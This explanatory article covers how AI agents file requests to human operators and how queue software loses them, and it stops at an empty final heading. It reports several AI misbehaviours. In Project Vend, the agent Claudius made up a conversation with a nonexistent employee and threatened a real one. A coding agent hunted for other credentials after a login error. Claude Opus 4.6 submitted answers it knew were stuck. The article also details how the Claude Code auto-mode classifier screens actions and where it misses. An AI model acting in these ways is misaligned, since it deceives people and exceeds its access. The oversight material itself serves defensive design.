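# Human operator queues for AI agents: how agents hand tasks to people, and how those tasks get lost

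## What an operator queue is and where the idea comes from

An operator queue is a stored, ordered list of AI agents' requests waiting for a person to handle them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and chooses its next step. Many agents eventually reach a step they cannot take, or may not take without permission. The agent then files a request, and the person who answers it or carries it out is the operator. The operator is often the engineer who started the agent in a small team, but in a large company it may be someone on duty who has never heard of the task.

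These queues fail in ordinary ways. Requests get lost, wait until the answer no longer matters, or get approved by someone who hasn't read them. The damage can go beyond delay, because for some actions the queue is the only place where a person sees what an agent is about to do.

### Three kinds of request

Suppose an agent is moving a service to a new database. It can copy the data, rewrite the code that reads it and run the tests. But it can't update the DNS record, which links the database's name to a network address so that other machines can find it, because it has no access to the account that holds the record. The new version must also be deployed to production, the systems that customers use. The agent is able to deploy it, but company policy requires a person to make that decision.

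The DNS change needs an action request, in which the agent asks a person to do something it cannot do. The deployment needs an approval request, in which the agent asks for permission to do something it could do itself. The agent may also ask a question when it needs only information or a preference, such as what time customers would least notice an interruption.

The effect of getting no answer depends on the request. If nobody answers the DNS request, the record stays as it is, whatever the agent does. If nobody answers the deployment request, only a rule or a technical block stops the agent from deploying, and a rule in the agent's instructions is a weaker safeguard than withholding a password. If a question goes unanswered, the agent can guess. The operator's work also differs, since an approval can take one click, while the DNS change requires logging in to another system and entering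 the correct value.

AgentRQ's *Agentic Workflow Patterns*, a short developer guide to its task manager for agents, gives an example of each from a similar setting. The agent asks for consent to delete an old table of users, for the keys to a payment service, and for a safe time to run a database migration. It files the last two requests together and continues with work that doesn't depend on them.

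### From a prompt in a session to a shared backlog

Many programmers know the approval request from coding tools that run in a terminal. The agent shows a proposed command and waits for the user to answer yes or no. The request exists only in that user's session, which is blocked until they answer. This works well enough while the user is watching, because they set the task themselves and can easily notice that the agent has stalled.

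It stops working when one person runs many agents. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), engineers at OpenAI, report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most people there could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what and found long tasks that had stalled halfway. This is a team's recollection of its own work, with no measurement behind it, but the mechanism is plausible.

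A shared backlog stores requests outside any session, so they remain after the agent that filed them shuts down. Several agents can file requests and several operators can answer them, and nobody needs to be at a screen when a request arrives. But the operator no longer has the task in mind, so each request has to include an explanation, and the software needs a way to find the agent again once there is an answer. An unanswered request is also easier to miss in a backlog, where it looks like every other row, than as a prompt holding up a session that someone is watching.

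The DNS request passes through these steps:

1. The agent finds that it cannot change the record, and asks for a person instead of looking for a way round.
2. It writes the request: which record, the old value and the new one, the reason, the latest useful time.
3. The queue software stores the request.
4. The request waits while operators deal with others.
5. An operator takes it, which tells colleagues to leave it alone.
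6. The operator reads it, judges whether the change is right, and makes it or refuses.
7. The operator or the software records a final state: done, refused, withdrawn, or expired with notice to the agent.
8. The answer travels back to the agent, which may have stopped running in the meantime.
9. The agent checks that the record now points to the new database and that nothing else has changed, and resumes.

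The deployment request takes the same path, except that the operator only decides whether to approve it, and the agent then runs the approved deployment. Any of these steps can go wrong. Software can drop a request between steps, and an operator who has approved forty deployments this week may approve the next one without reading it. A request is lost if it never reaches a final state and nobody is due to look at it again.

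### Ticketing, Mechanical Turk and WS-HumanTask

Most of this is older than AI agents. IT departments have used tickets for decades. An employee who needs access to a system files a ticket, which gets a number, a priority, an assignee and a status, and stays open until somebody closes it. Operator queues borrow nearly all of that vocabulary. But an employee whose ticket has sat for a week will call or visit the help desk, while an agent will follow up only if somebody has built it to.

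Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let software request work from people. A program posts a small job, such as labelling a photograph, and a price. A person accepts the job, and the result goes back to the program. The workers are strangers, so the service suits jobs that need no access to the company's systems and no knowledge of the company, which rules out the DNS change. The website Rentahuman.ai has since offered agents a similar market for physical errands, with payment in stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the site is probably a joke.

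The closest predecessor of the operator queue is a technical specification, *Web Services Human Task (WS-HumanTask), Version 1.0* (Agrawal, Amend and colleagues, 2007), which came from six software firms, including IBM, SAP and Oracle. OASIS, a consortium that publishes technical standards, then developed version 1.1 (OASIS, *Web Services*, 2010). That version reached the rank of Committee Specification, which is below a full standard, although people often call it one. In 2012, after fixing about a dozen minor defects, the OASIS committee had no plans to take it further.

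Its central idea is that a human task is a service which a person happens to perform. The task has two interfaces. A program calls one of them, as it would call any other service, and people use the other to find and work on what is waiting for them. OASIS gives each task a state, and the main ones fit the database move closely:

| State | Meaning | The DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The task exists but is not yet open to anyone | The agent has just filed it |
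| Ready | Several people could take it | It is on the infrastructure team's list |
| Reserved | It has one owner | An engineer has claimed it |
| InProgress | The owner has started work | She is editing the record |
| Completed | The work ended successfully | The record points to the new database |
| Failed | The work ended unsuccessfully | Another team has locked the record |

A 2008 working message from the OASIS committee lists four more task states: Suspended, Error, Exited and Obsolete. An owner can release a task back to the others, delegate it to a named colleague or forward it. Designers can also set deadlines that, when missed, trigger an escalation, which passes the unanswered task to somebody else. In the specification's example, this happens when nobody has started work on a claim for money within three days. If the claim is below 10,000, the people who could have taken it get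 a reminder, and the regional manager is also notified if the priority is high. If it is 10,000 or more, the task moves to one person, Alan.

The rules for these states allow a correctly stored request to go unread in two ways. If only one person could take a task, the software moves it straight to Reserved, so the task can have an owner who has never looked at it. The software also creates a task even if its search for suitable people finds nobody or fails to run, and the task then stays in Created until an administrator names someone. OASIS also distinguishes tasks from notifications, which are one-way messages with no deadline and no expected reply. An agent that sends its DNS request as a chat message has in effect sent a notification, and will wait for an answer that nobody is obliged to give.

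In the specification, a designer decides beforehand which steps need a person. Its mortgage process, for example, requires manual approval when the value exceeds a set amount, and the task has a fixed form. An agent, by contrast, often has to work out partway through a job that it needs a person, and then explain why in its own words.

### What agents file today, and who answers

At OpenAI the queue runs mostly from people to agents. Kotliarskyi and colleagues built Symphony, which watches a task board in the issue tracker Linear and starts a coding agent for every open issue. Work returns to people mainly when a run ends with its issue in a state such as "Human Review", or when an agent files a new issue about a problem it noticed, for engineers to evaluate and schedule. OpenAI reports that the number of accepted code changes rose by 500% on some teams in the first three weeks, but does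 not report how closely anyone read the changes.

Symphony's scheduler looks for work only in the tracker's active states, by default "Todo" and "In Progress". When an issue moves to "Human Review", the scheduler stops the agent and keeps its files, and the next step depends on somebody reading the board. If the agent working on the database move filed "change the DNS record" as an ordinary issue in "Todo", Symphony would start another agent on it, very likely one without DNS access either. A tracker used by both agents and people therefore needs a state or label that reserves action requests for people.

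The Symphony specification requires only that requests made during a run not stall it indefinitely. An implementation may grant them, show them to an operator, resolve them automatically or fail the run. Its example for trusted settings approves commands and file changes automatically and treats a request for user input as a failure, so the scheduler tries again without the question being answered. OpenSymphony, a separate software package, similarly tells its agents never to ask a person for follow-up work, to stop only for a true blocker such as missing permissions, and to write the blocker down and move the issue on. The DNS request would then be recorded in a note, and someone would have to read the note to act on it.

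Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has built a queue that is closer to the help desk. Its undated documentation page, *Human-in-the-loop task center*, describes a shared list in which each task has a severity, a due date, a status and an assignee, who may be a person or a group. A dashboard counts the open, critical and overdue tasks. Automations file two types of task. In a form task, the operator fills in fields and submits them, which would suit the deployment approval. In a chat task, the agent asks questions in ordinary language and closes the task itself when it judges that it has enough information. A task's status can be Open, Completed or Archived. An operator who cannot resolve a chat task archives it, and the agent treats that as an exception. Operators can also archive a task just to clear it from view, so someone tidying the list could lead an agent to treat its question as one the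 operator couldn't resolve.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent asked people to do physical work. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, requested labour through an email tool made for the experiment, and Andon Labs staff came to restock the shelves. Its instructions said that Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical work but answered questions for free. Claudius once described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. A stored list of requests, rather than just an exchange of messages, would at least have given the agent something to check its account against.

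In the second phase, with newer models, Anthropic gave Claudius no means of payment so that it would always check with a person before buying. Each request for a person to make a purchase therefore also served as an approval request. This is more reliable than instructing the agent to ask first, because it works even when the agent forgets the instruction, but a person has to make every purchase. Other approvals went to a second AI agent acting as chief executive. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. Anthropic observed that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. An AI approver can reduce an operator's workload, but no person reviews the requests it handles alone. Andon Labs has since gone further with physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent named Luna hired two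 full-time workers at the company's San Francisco store, with Andon Labs as their legal employer.

Small developers have built much the same design with very little software. Mumega's *Human Queue* posts tasks to a channel on the chat service Discord, where team members claim and close them with typed commands. Tasks that an AI has failed twice go there automatically. Whoff's *Why your AI agent needs a Will-actions queue* describes a table in a text file that lists each request with its impact and filing date. The agent rereads the file every thirty minutes to check whether anyone has acted. An earlier version sent the requests as Slack messages, but the developer got tired of the notifications and muted the channel, and the requests piled up unseen. The developer was still slow to act after the switch to the table, and for about a week the agent found the same three requests open at every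 check.

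## When an agent asks for a person, and what the request must say

An agent turns to a person when it lacks the access or ability to take a step, when a rule reserves the step for people, or when it is unsure what to do. All three happen in the database move, where the agent can't make the DNS change itself, a rule reserves the deployment for people, and the agent is unsure about the timing.

### What triggers a request

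Missing access is the easiest trigger to detect, because the agent's attempt fails. The danger is that the agent then looks for another way in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for access, it began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work. An agent on the database move could find an administrator's DNS password in the same way. Missing ability is harder to detect, since an agent that can't solve a problem may keep trying. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent call a person if it enters a loop or exceeds its maximum number of reasoning steps.

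A reserved action produces no error, because the agent can carry it out, so somebody has to write the rule beforehand and software has to recognise the action when it comes up. *A2H* uses a list of actions that need approval, such as deleting a database or transferring money.

When an agent is uncertain, there may be no error and no list entry, so it has to notice the problem itself. Uncertainty seems to be the most common trigger in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. These proportions are rough because a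 Claude model did the sorting and privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions.

### A decision rule

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, combines success probability, irreversibility and cost in one rule. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its action will succeed, τ a threshold, c the cost of the action and B the budget. The agent asks a person if:

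p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or c > B

The threshold can come from comparing costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives it for an agent that either acts or escalates, meaning it hands the decision to a person. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, h the cost of the person's time, and w the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − p)w on average, and escalating costs h. Escalating therefore costs less when h < (1 − p)w, which is equivalent to p < 1 − h/w, so the best threshold is τ = 1 − h/w.

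Suppose reviewing the deployment takes an operator 10 minutes, and repairing a failed deployment would take staff 300 minutes. The threshold is then 1 − 10/300, or about 97%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 95% should ask, while one that estimates 99% could go ahead if no policy requires a person to decide. The agent doesn't need this calculation for the DNS change, because it can't make the change without access.

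Irreversible actions get their own condition because w is hard to estimate when nobody can repair the damage. As w grows, the threshold approaches 1 and the agent asks every time, however confident it is. The team can undo the deployment by restoring the old version, but it can't undo the deletion of the old database. Asking about every irreversible action needn't flood the queue. Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls from its public API, again with Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would make about eight requests per thousand calls, though one that manages infrastructure would probably make more.

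The formula assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior agent. If the senior is right with probability q, the threshold at the last step becomes q − h/w. With q at 0.9, the deployment threshold falls to about 0.87, and a junior that is 95% sure does better alone. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because handing over also saves the junior's remaining steps. This applies when the senior's judgement replaces the junior's. An operator reviewing a deployment can instead add to the agent's checks, so asking may still be worthwhile even if the operator is sometimes wrong.

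A bigger weakness is that the agent estimates p itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then estimated the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its decisions. That accuracy was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to hand decisions over even when it was very likely to be right. When models weren't told the accuracy, they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. An agent that overestimates its chances by five points would ask about the deployment only when its true chance was below about 92%, instead of 97%.

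Instructions and training can help agents choose better between acting and asking. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly 87% of the time, up from 65%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of how to weigh the penalties, after which it chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt still included the accuracy figure, and without it the score fell to about 84%. Production deployments don't come with that figure, which is a good reason to set by policy when an agent must ask, however confident it is.

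### How auto mode selects actions

Claude Code used to ask its user, by default, before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Each action passes through up to three checks:

1. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add their own permissions, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.
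2. The software allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier, which is itself a language model, decides whether to allow everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

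The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including one for production deployments. It also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

Most blocks go back to the agent first, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent may then ask the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user interface, as in a scheduled job, it ends the process instead. An agent working on the database move overnight could therefore stop without leaving a request for anyone. A team that combines auto mode with an operator queue needs to give the agent a tool for filing requests and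 tell it to use the tool when the classifier blocks a deployment.

Anthropic designed the classifier to never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the user runs the command, the agent's request becomes an action request instead of an approval request.

Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous calls through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the dangerous ones, or about nine of the 52, though that sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier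 had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it could take "Finish the database move today" as permission to deploy.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 7% of them after the changes, down from 12%. In a separate experiment, the classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the database deployment is such a change.

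### Disagreement about what is risky

A classifier needs examples of which actions should reach a person, and people may not agree on them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to label, such as installing a software package or deploying to staging, a test copy of production. Three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, then labelled the same actions.

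Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, with a two-rater kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona agreed less with each of them, at 0.42 and 0.47. It called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious persona called 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's own in 74% of cases.

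These results are weak evidence of how often real operators would disagree, because Turan gave the personas different attitudes to risk, which made some disagreement likely. The experiment does show that the same action can get a different label when only the rater's tolerance for risk changes, and the company should choose how much risk to tolerate.

Turan also scored the actions with an automated guard and assigned penalties to its mistakes: 50 for letting through an action that it should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting a person over a safe one. The setting with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a person. That result depends heavily on the 50-to-1 ratio and on a set of actions full of hard cases, and Turan's simulation of tiring reviewers suggests that sending them everything would let more dangerous actions through. For actions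 that a company can name in advance, a plain rule such as "a person approves every deployment to production" avoids arguments over what counts as risky.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they need information from a person. It used 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, with three to five obstacles added to each. Some obstacles were missing facts, such as how fast a pit stop had to be to count as "quick" in a question about motor racing. Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the obstacles. An agent had to resolve every obstacle to pass a task.

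The table shows how often a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then with the model deciding when to ask.

| Model | Queries, all information | Queries, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
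| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Agents could also fail by asking too many questions, so Trinh and colleagues scored the questions separately. Their measure, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five obstacles by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on database queries, at 57.5%. In software engineering, every model asked about fewer than half of the obstacles.

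The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions in the query tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A useful request may therefore exist in an agent's reasoning and never reach a human operator.

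Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in June 2026 on the leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which Scale AI built and runs. It passed 27.7% of all tasks, compared with 24.3% for Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, so newer models may well do better. The benchmark covers only missing knowledge, so it doesn't test whether an agent would ask for the DNS change or stop before a deployment it had the power to run.

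Asking late can be nearly as bad as not asking. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the agent's work. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents given three attempts succeeded at least once 40% of the time if they never learned the missing goal, 78% if they learned it after 10% of the expected work, and 50% if they learned it after 30%. After 70%, learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful until roughly halfway through the work. Supplying it at 90% lowered success to 25%, from 33% for agents that never received it.

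Late answers sometimes helped, although the paper's abstract claims that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. In code repair, agents told about a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through the task succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% when they were never told. Some of these groups contained very few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

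Gulati and colleagues timed the arrival of the answer, and an agent using an operator queue has to wait for that answer, so it should file its request as soon as it knows what it needs. For example, it can request the DNS change once it has the new database's address, before everything else is ready.

When the models in the same study could choose whether and when to ask, they didn't ask early. Each of three models ran 100 sessions on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh because every task lacked information, although agents could complete some of the tasks without it.

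Training can improve when agents ask and what they ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instructions alone weren't enough for the models tested, which either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng trained a model with separate rewards for when it asked and for how much the answer helped. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also scores the decision to stop asking, by comparing the model's choices with those of a strong reference strategy.

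Evidence from actual use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On those complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the study's summary, reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff. Anthropic cautions that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and the agent probably should have asked in at least some of those cases.

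People can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Anthropic found that users who had done about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%, even though they let the agent run without manual approval more often. When requests go to a shared backlog, often nobody is watching the agent work, so its own decision to stop matters much more.

### A complete request for the deployment

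*A2H* requires a request to contain a reason, the context and the input the agent needs from the person. That may be enough for a question about timing, but an approval request for a deployment needs more, because the operator has to judge what could go wrong and what the permission would cover. For the database move, the agent might send the following request, with invented details:

| Field | The agent's request |
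|---|---|
| Exact action | Deploy build 7f3c of the orders service, version 4.12, to all six production servers, two at a time. |
| Reason | Version 4.12 can read both the old and the new database. Version 4.11, now running, can read only the old one, so 4.12 must be in place before anyone changes the DNS record. Policy requires a person to approve production deployments. |
| Evidence | Build 7f3c passed all 1,204 automated tests at 09:40 today (link to results). It ran on staging for 24 hours with no increase in errors (link to graph). I haven't tested it above half of normal peak traffic. |
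| What it could damage | If the new version fails, customers may be unable to place orders. A fault in the first pair of servers would affect about a third of orders. The deployment doesn't delete or convert any data. |
| How to undo it | Redeploy version 4.11, which takes about five minutes. This works only until the DNS record changes. After that, an operator must first restore the record and copy any new orders back to the old database. |
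| Deadline | 15:00 today. Traffic is low from 15:00 to 17:00, and the next quiet period is tomorrow at the same time. |
| If nobody answers | I will not deploy. The request will expire at 15:00, and I will file a new one for tomorrow with fresh test results. The old version will keep running, and we will pay for both databases for another day. |
| How I will check completion | All six servers report build 7f3c, a test order succeeds, and errors stay below 0.5% for 30 minutes. If any check fails, I will redeploy version 4.11 and report it. Please treat this rollback as part of the approval. |

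Each field supplies something the operator would otherwise have to guess. The build number ties the approval to code that has passed its tests. The admission about peak traffic shows where the evidence stops, and may be a reason to insist on the quiet period. The operator can see from the undo field that a rollback gets harder once the DNS record changes, and may want to delay that change until the new version has run for a while. The field on silence prevents the agent from treating an unanswered request as permission.

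Software should fill in as much of the request as possible, because an agent can write a convincing explanation for a bad action. Anthropic keeps such explanations away from its classifier for this reason, but a queue operator has to read them. The deployment system can supply the build number and test results, while the agent writes the reason and the risks. The software can also attach an idempotency key, an identifier that keeps a repeated request from causing a second deployment.

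The DNS request needs most of the same fields, but it must describe the action precisely enough for a person to carry out, including the exact new value for the operator to copy. If the request said only "Point the database at the new server", the operator would have to look up the address, and a mistake could send customers' orders to the wrong machine.

### What a bad request leaves out

An agent could easily send this message instead:

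> The database migration is finished and all tests pass. OK to deploy to production?

Even if everything in the request is true, an operator who has never heard of the task won't know which service the agent means, which build it wants to deploy or whether the tests ran on that build. "Finished" is also misleading, because the DNS record still points to the old database. The operator would have to find the agent's session, read through its commands, compare the build with the test results and ask a colleague whether the new version works with the old database. They would also have to work out how to roll back the deployment and whether it can wait until tomorrow.

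A short request can make careful review take much longer than the ten minutes assumed for it, while approving takes one click.

A plain "yes" also leaves unclear what the operator has approved. If the deployment fails and the agent corrects the code, it could treat the earlier answer as covering the new build, although the operator has never seen the new code. An approval that names build 7f3c doesn't extend to the next build, so the agent would have to file a new request.

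## How requests are stored, and how software loses them

Once the agent has written a complete request for the DNS change, the software must keep it until an operator deals with it, which may take ten minutes or a weekend. In that time, servers can restart, connections can fail and people can go home.

### States and the no-loss rule

A database table with one row per request is enough for most queues. Each row holds the request itself, its state, an owner, a deadline and the time of the next check. A small set of states covers both action requests and approval requests:

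| State | The DNS request | Owner | Can move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | It is on the infrastructure team's list | The engineer on duty | Claimed, Returning, Held, Withdrawn |
| Claimed | An engineer is working on it | That engineer | Open, Returning, Withdrawn |
| Returning | The queue has an outcome, but the agent hasn't confirmed receiving it | The queue's maintainer | Done, Refused, Expired, Held |
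| Held | The software has repeatedly failed to deliver the request or its outcome | The queue's maintainer | Open, Returning, Withdrawn |
| Done, Refused, Withdrawn or Expired | Nothing more will happen | Nobody | No other state |

If the software marked the request Done as soon as the engineer changed the record, it would have no reason to check that the answer reached the waiting agent. Render, a cloud hosting company, uses the term "lost-resume gap" for cases where the approval is in the database but the trigger that should restart the agent fails or never fires. Render says this is one of four patterns behind most production incidents with this kind of design, but it gives no figures.

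If the agent withdraws the DNS request while an engineer is editing the record, the software has to tell her, and the change may still happen. *Tasks*, a draft extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects AI agents to tools, has the same limit. A server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it needn't stop the work, and the task can still end as completed.

One rule prevents loss: every request is either in a final state or has an owner and a set time for its next check. The database can enforce most of this itself with a constraint on the table:

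```
CHECK (state IN ('done', 'refused', 'withdrawn', 'expired')
       OR (owner IS NOT NULL AND next_check IS NOT NULL))
```

The database then rejects any write that would leave an unfinished request without an owner. Under WS-HumanTask, a task could stay in the Created state because the search found nobody suitable. Here the software would have to name a fallback owner before saving the row.

The constraint doesn't ensure that anyone carries out the check or that the owner still works at the company. The rule also doesn't prevent delay, since software can check an unanswered request every hour for a month. Each request therefore needs a deadline. Akka, which sells software for running agents, recommends saving the escalation and expiry times when the agent pauses, so that the outcome is defined even if nobody decides. It also saves the list of people who may decide, because a later change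 to permissions could otherwise widen that list without anyone noticing.

### Saving the request

The rule protects only the requests in the table. When the agent asks for the DNS change, the software needs to save both the request and the agent's state, which includes the fact that it is waiting for an answer. If the software saves them separately, a crash between the two writes leaves one without the other. The agent may then wait for an answer to a request that doesn't exist, or an engineer may change the DNS record for an agent that has restarted from an earlier point and is about to ask again.

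The fix is to write both in a single transaction, a group of database writes that either all take effect or all fail. If the process crashes before the transaction finishes, the database keeps neither write. The agent then restarts from its last saved state and reaches the DNS step again, so it repeats some work but doesn't lose the request.

Many teams keep their requests in a separate ticketing system, and one transaction can't cover two systems. The usual solution is a transactional outbox:

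1. In one transaction, the software saves the agent's state, the request, and a message addressed to the ticketing system. The message goes into a table called the outbox.
2. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends each message.
3. When the ticketing system confirms that it has the message, the relay marks it as sent.
4. If no confirmation comes, the relay sends the message again.

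A crash at any of these steps delays the message without losing it. But the ticketing system sometimes receives the same message twice, for example when the relay crashes after sending a message and before marking it.

Under the MCP draft, a server may not give out a task's ID until a lookup of that ID would succeed, so an agent that has an ID can rely on a record existing. The draft also advises the agent's side to store the ID durably, because an agent that loses it in a crash can't find out what happened to the task.

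An agent that sends its DNS request only as a chat message creates no record of it in the queue. The fix is to save the record first and have the relay post a message that links to it. Then, if someone mutes the channel, the request stays open and its next check still happens.

The requests an agent framework announces can also differ from the ones it stores. LangGraph, a LangChain library for building agents as a graph of steps, has "interrupts" that pause an agent until a person responds. *Interrupt Inconsistency (LangGraph 1.x)*, a user's forum post, describes a server that announced an interrupt in its live event stream while its stored list of interrupts was empty. On the user's own computer, the opposite happened. This is one user's report with no established cause, but it is a reason to test that a request shown on screen is also stored.

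### While the request waits

A request can be safely in the table while the agent that filed it exists only in a server's memory. If the company restarts the server that evening to update its software, the restart erases the agent. When an engineer changes the DNS record the next morning, there is no agent to notify. Render also lists this failure, in which a developer holds the state in memory "just for now", the prototype goes into production unchanged, and the first redeployment breaks it.

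A durable workflow avoids this by saving the result of each step as the agent completes it. After a crash, another process loads those results and continues from the first unfinished step. DBOS, which makes software for such workflows, keeps the agent's progress, the deadline and the operator's reply in the same database. A team can test such a setup with little effort by restarting the service while an approval is pending. In the tutorial by Restate, a similar product, the reader does this and sees that the service continues to wait for the approval.

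Some tools leave this protection out by default. TanStack, which makes libraries for web applications, warns in its documentation that its interrupts are "ephemeral". Its server rebuilds the pending requests from the conversation history that the user's browser or app sends back. A small application can therefore work without a database, but this approach doesn't provide recovery after a restart or guarantee that an answer takes effect exactly once.

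Software can also lose work when its developers leave data out of the saved state. *Fix StateGraph losing loop iteration results when HIL interrupt occurs*, an issue by joevagyok on the tracker for the website software Drupal, describes a workflow that repeated a step for each item in a list. When the workflow paused for a person, the pause and the request survived, but the results for the items it had already processed were lost because the checkpoint didn't contain them.

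The operator can disappear as easily as the agent. An engineer claims the DNS request, gets called to an outage and forgets about it. Her claim tells her colleagues to leave the request alone, so it is now worse off than if she had never touched it. The remedy is a lease, a claim that lapses after a set time unless she renews it. With a 30-minute lease, the claim could look like this:

```
UPDATE requests
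SET state = 'claimed', owner = 'maria', claim_no = claim_no + 1,
    next_check = now() + interval '30 minutes'
WHERE id = 4127 AND state = 'open';
```

If two engineers click at the same moment, the last line makes the database change the row for only one of them and report to the other that no row matched. The lease's end time is also the time of the next check, so a claimed request still satisfies the no-loss rule. Renewal should depend on something the engineer does, because a browser tab that renews the lease automatically will keep renewing it all weekend on an abandoned laptop.

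A lease can also expire while its holder is still working. Suppose Maria takes 40 minutes, and after 30 her colleague Tom claims the request. His claim raises the claim number by one, so the software can match Maria's report to the old claim and show it to Tom instead of closing the request. But the DNS provider can't check claim numbers, so both of them can still edit the record, and Tom has to check its current value before changing it. A lease somewhat longer than the job usually takes makes such collisions rare.

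### Duplicates and silent deletions

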